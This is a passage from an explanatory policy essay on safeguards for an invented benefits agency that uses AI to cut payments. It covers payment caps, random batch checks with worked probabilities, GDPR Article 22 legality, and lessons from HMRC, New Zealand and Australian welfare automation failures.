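
The invented agency defines serious harm as losing more than €300 of a month's €1,200. It then applies the four questions for deciding which uses need hard limits. One error can take someone's whole payment, and arrears paid in six weeks don't cover this week's rent. If only 1 in 10 errors would cost someone more than €300, there would be 250 serious harms in a year of 250 working days. Reviewers would have to catch 99.6% of errors to bring that down to one, and they catch 20%. But a computer can easily compare a new payment with an old one, so the agency puts two hard limits in its payment system:

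- The AI cannot cut a payment by more than 10%, or €120. Only a person can make a larger cut.
- Nobody can recover a debt that the AI has found until 30 days after the decision. If the agency reverses a decision, the system pays the arrears automatically.

The second limit gives people time to challenge a false debt of the kind Robodebt produced. After the 30 days, repayments have to count towards the same €120 limit. Otherwise a €120 cut and a €200 repayment could together take €320 in one month.

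The cap costs money when a cut is correct. If someone has lost all entitlement, the agency overpays them by €1,080 a month until a person decides the case. The cap also does not protect new applicants, who have no existing payment and could be wrongly refused the full €1,200. If the agency later uses the AI for new claims, it should let the system approve them but not refuse them.

### Checking decisions in batches

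The agency also stops asking staff to approve every decision. It releases each day's decisions in five batches of 200 and holds each batch until reviewers have checked 20 random cases. Reviewers spend 15 minutes deciding each case themselves, without seeing the AI's answer. Checking 100 cases a day still takes 25 hours of staff time, but four people can finish a batch in 75 minutes.

Suppose these reviewers find 80% of the errors in the cases they check. When 30% of decisions are wrong, they have a 24% chance of finding an error in each case (0.3 × 0.8). The chance that they find no errors in the 20 cases is 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4%, so the agency will almost certainly discover the faulty update in the first batch, before anyone loses money.

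Faults are harder to find when they are smaller or when reviewers are less careful. The table gives the chance that checking 20 cases reveals at least one error.

| Share of decisions wrong | Reviewers find 80% of errors | Reviewers find 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4% |
| 5% | 56% | 18% |
| 30% | 99.6% | 71% |

At the ordinary error rate, the check flags only about 15% of batches. The 100 cases checked each day contain one error on average, so about 9 of the 10 wrongful cuts take effect, one more than when staff spent 90 seconds on every case. Sampling protects people from a sudden failure of the whole system, but they have to rely on the €120 cap for protection from everyday errors.

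The agency also needs a rule for flagged batches. Checking the other 180 cases in a flagged batch would take 45 hours, and three or four batches would be flagged in a normal week. A quicker rule is to check 20 more cases and stop the system only if at least one of them also contains an error. This adds a little under 4 hours of checking a day on average and stops a normal batch about once every nine working days. The chance of missing a faulty batch rises to about 0.8%.

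False alarms could make this unworkable. If reviewers wrongly dispute 5% of correct decisions, they will flag 64% of batches even when the AI has made no mistakes. A second person should therefore confirm each reported error before it counts.

The 80% is the least certain number here. To measure it to within 5 percentage points, the agency would need about 250 seeded errors, which would take 50 working days at five a day. Even then, the figure is an average, so reviewers could still approve every batch if the update misapplies a rule that they also misread.

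### Rehearsing the faulty day

In the all-approvals rehearsal, the faulty update makes 300 wrongful cuts. The people affected lose up to €120 each, or up to €36,000 in total, and none of them suffers serious harm by the agency's definition.

One day is too short a test, though. HMRC scaled up its enquiries in mid-September 2025 and noticed the problem in mid-October, after claimants and members of parliament contacted it. Over 20 working days, the invented agency's faulty update would wrongly cut the payments of 6,000 people.

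The longer rehearsal also reveals a mistake in the cap. The payment system compares each cut with the previous month's payment, so it allows a 10% cut every month. A payment of €1,200 falls to €1,080, then €972, then €874.80, so in the third month the recipient gets over €325 less than the original amount. The agency changes the cap so that it is measured from the last amount a person confirmed. Even a steady loss of €120 a month adds up to €360 after three months, so the agency also makes each cut expire after two payments unless a person confirms it.

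The agency can also limit the number of cuts in each batch, which requires no reviewers. An ordinary batch contains about 20 cuts, while a batch from the faulty update contains about 78 (60 wrongful and 18 correct). A program that blocks any batch with more than 40 cuts would stop the update at once. It would miss a fault that produced the usual number of cuts but for the wrong people, so the agency still needs the random checks.

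### For whom is €120 already serious?

A household that spends €1,150 a month on rent, food and heating has €50 to spare, so a €120 cut leaves it unable to pay a bill. If 1 in 10 recipients are in this position, errors on the faulty day seriously harm about 30 people, and ordinary errors seriously harm nearly one more person every working day. The design fails the rehearsal because the agency chose a threshold that suits people with some savings.

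New Zealand recently had to apologise to beneficiaries whose payments stopped even though they had done everything asked of them. 1News' *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026) reports that a 2025 law made some beneficiaries reconfirm their circumstances at least every 52 weeks, and that staff could not process all the paperwork in time. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* puts the average arrears at NZ$390 for people on main benefits, with the highest close to NZ$3,000. The Ministry of Social Development paid the arrears, but accepts in its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* that even a short suspension could have caused a lot of anxiety and trouble meeting costs.

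The agency could set the cap at zero for people it knows are at risk, such as those with rent arrears or a recent period of homelessness. This would help, but its records will miss many others who are at risk. Someone hiding from a violent partner, for example, may not have told the agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, about an Australian scheme, describes people on income support as economically vulnerable in general and often vulnerable in other ways.

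Giving everyone a month's notice before any cut is safer. When HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, it began giving claimants at least a month to send evidence before suspending a payment. It also capped new cases at 50 a week at first and had a separate team check how staff handled every case. HMRC still expects to suspend payments to people who don't reply, some of whom may be too ill to open their post. If a claimant doesn't reply, the invented agency should pass the case to a person who tries to phone them, and anyone whose payment it cuts by mistake should be able to get emergency money the same day.

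A month's notice delays the 90 correct cuts made each day. If those cuts average €120 a month, the delay costs the agency €10,800 a day, or €2.7 million a year, unless it recovers the money later. Someone accountable has to decide whether the protection is worth that much. It probably is for people with only €50 to spare. The agency could reduce the cost by shortening the notice for anyone who confirms by phone that their cut is correct.

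### Does the design meet the law?

Sampling creates a legal problem. A person reviews only 100 of the day's 1,000 cases. The other 900 decisions are probably "solely automated" under Article 22 of the GDPR, because whoever releases the batch doesn't consider each claimant in it. The old 90-second approvals might not have counted as real human involvement either, but an agency that moves to sampling gives up the argument that a person was involved in most of its decisions.

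Only one of Article 22's three exceptions fits, a law that authorises the automated decisions. The contract exception doesn't fit because a statutory benefit is not a contract, and the consent exception doesn't fit because someone who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely. Under *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject* of the GDPR, the law must also contain suitable safeguards. These may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The agency can't pass such a law itself or substitute its own policy on batch checks.

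The EU is revising the GDPR, but the changes seem unlikely to help. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. A June draft of the Council's position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the right in Article 22 and clarifies the exception for contracts, which a benefits agency can't use.

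Without an authorising law, a person has to decide each cut. At 15 minutes a case, 100 cuts a day take 25 hours of staff time, which doubles the agency's daily review time to 50 hours. If an hour of staff time costs €40, the extra work costs €1,000 a day or €250,000 a year. Phone calls would add to that, since HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls for its 23,794 enquiries. Having people decide the cuts may not fully resolve the legal problem, because decisions to renew or raise a payment also have legal effects. Few people would contest an increase, but the agency should still get legal advice before it automates renewals or increases.

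A new law does not automatically change the software an agency uses. Australia passed legislation in 2022 that required a person to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before a payment was reduced or cancelled. An automated system still ended the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. In the invented agency, the payment system should block any reduction or cancellation unless a named official has decided to make it.

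### Leaving cuts to people

Once a person decides every cut, the agency no longer needs most of the batch checks. The AI can keep or raise payments and suggest cases where a cut may be due. Staff spend a combined 25 hours a day on the 100 suggested cuts and another 5 hours checking 20 cases chosen at random from the rest, in case the AI has overlooked people who should get more. The total is 30 hours a day, only 5 more than the agency spent on 90-second approvals.

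On an ordinary day, reviewers who find 80% of errors stop 8 of the 10 wrongful cuts, so 2 take effect instead of 9. On the faulty day, the AI suggests about 390 cuts and staff have time to review 100. The rest wait, and the claimants keep their full payment in the meantime. In New Zealand, by contrast, claimants lost money when staff fell behind. Waiting costs the agency little, about €27 when a correct cut of €200 a month is delayed by four days.

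The usual objection is that governments need automation to deal with fraud and error. HMRC estimates that even its troubled first rollout saved £60 million, and the National Audit Office wants it to keep trying new methods. An agency can keep much of that benefit if software finds the doubtful cases and people decide them. Australia is also moving towards human decisions. In December 2025, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that people would make the decisions and consider matters such as the risk of homelessness and family violence. The department said it would keep payment reductions and cancellations paused until it could clearly show the process was lawful.

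Human decisions still need limits. Two wrongful cuts a day add up to 500 a year, and an official who can stop a whole payment can do more damage with one lapse than the capped AI could. The month's notice should therefore apply to officials' cuts too, and a second official should decide separately on any cut above €120.
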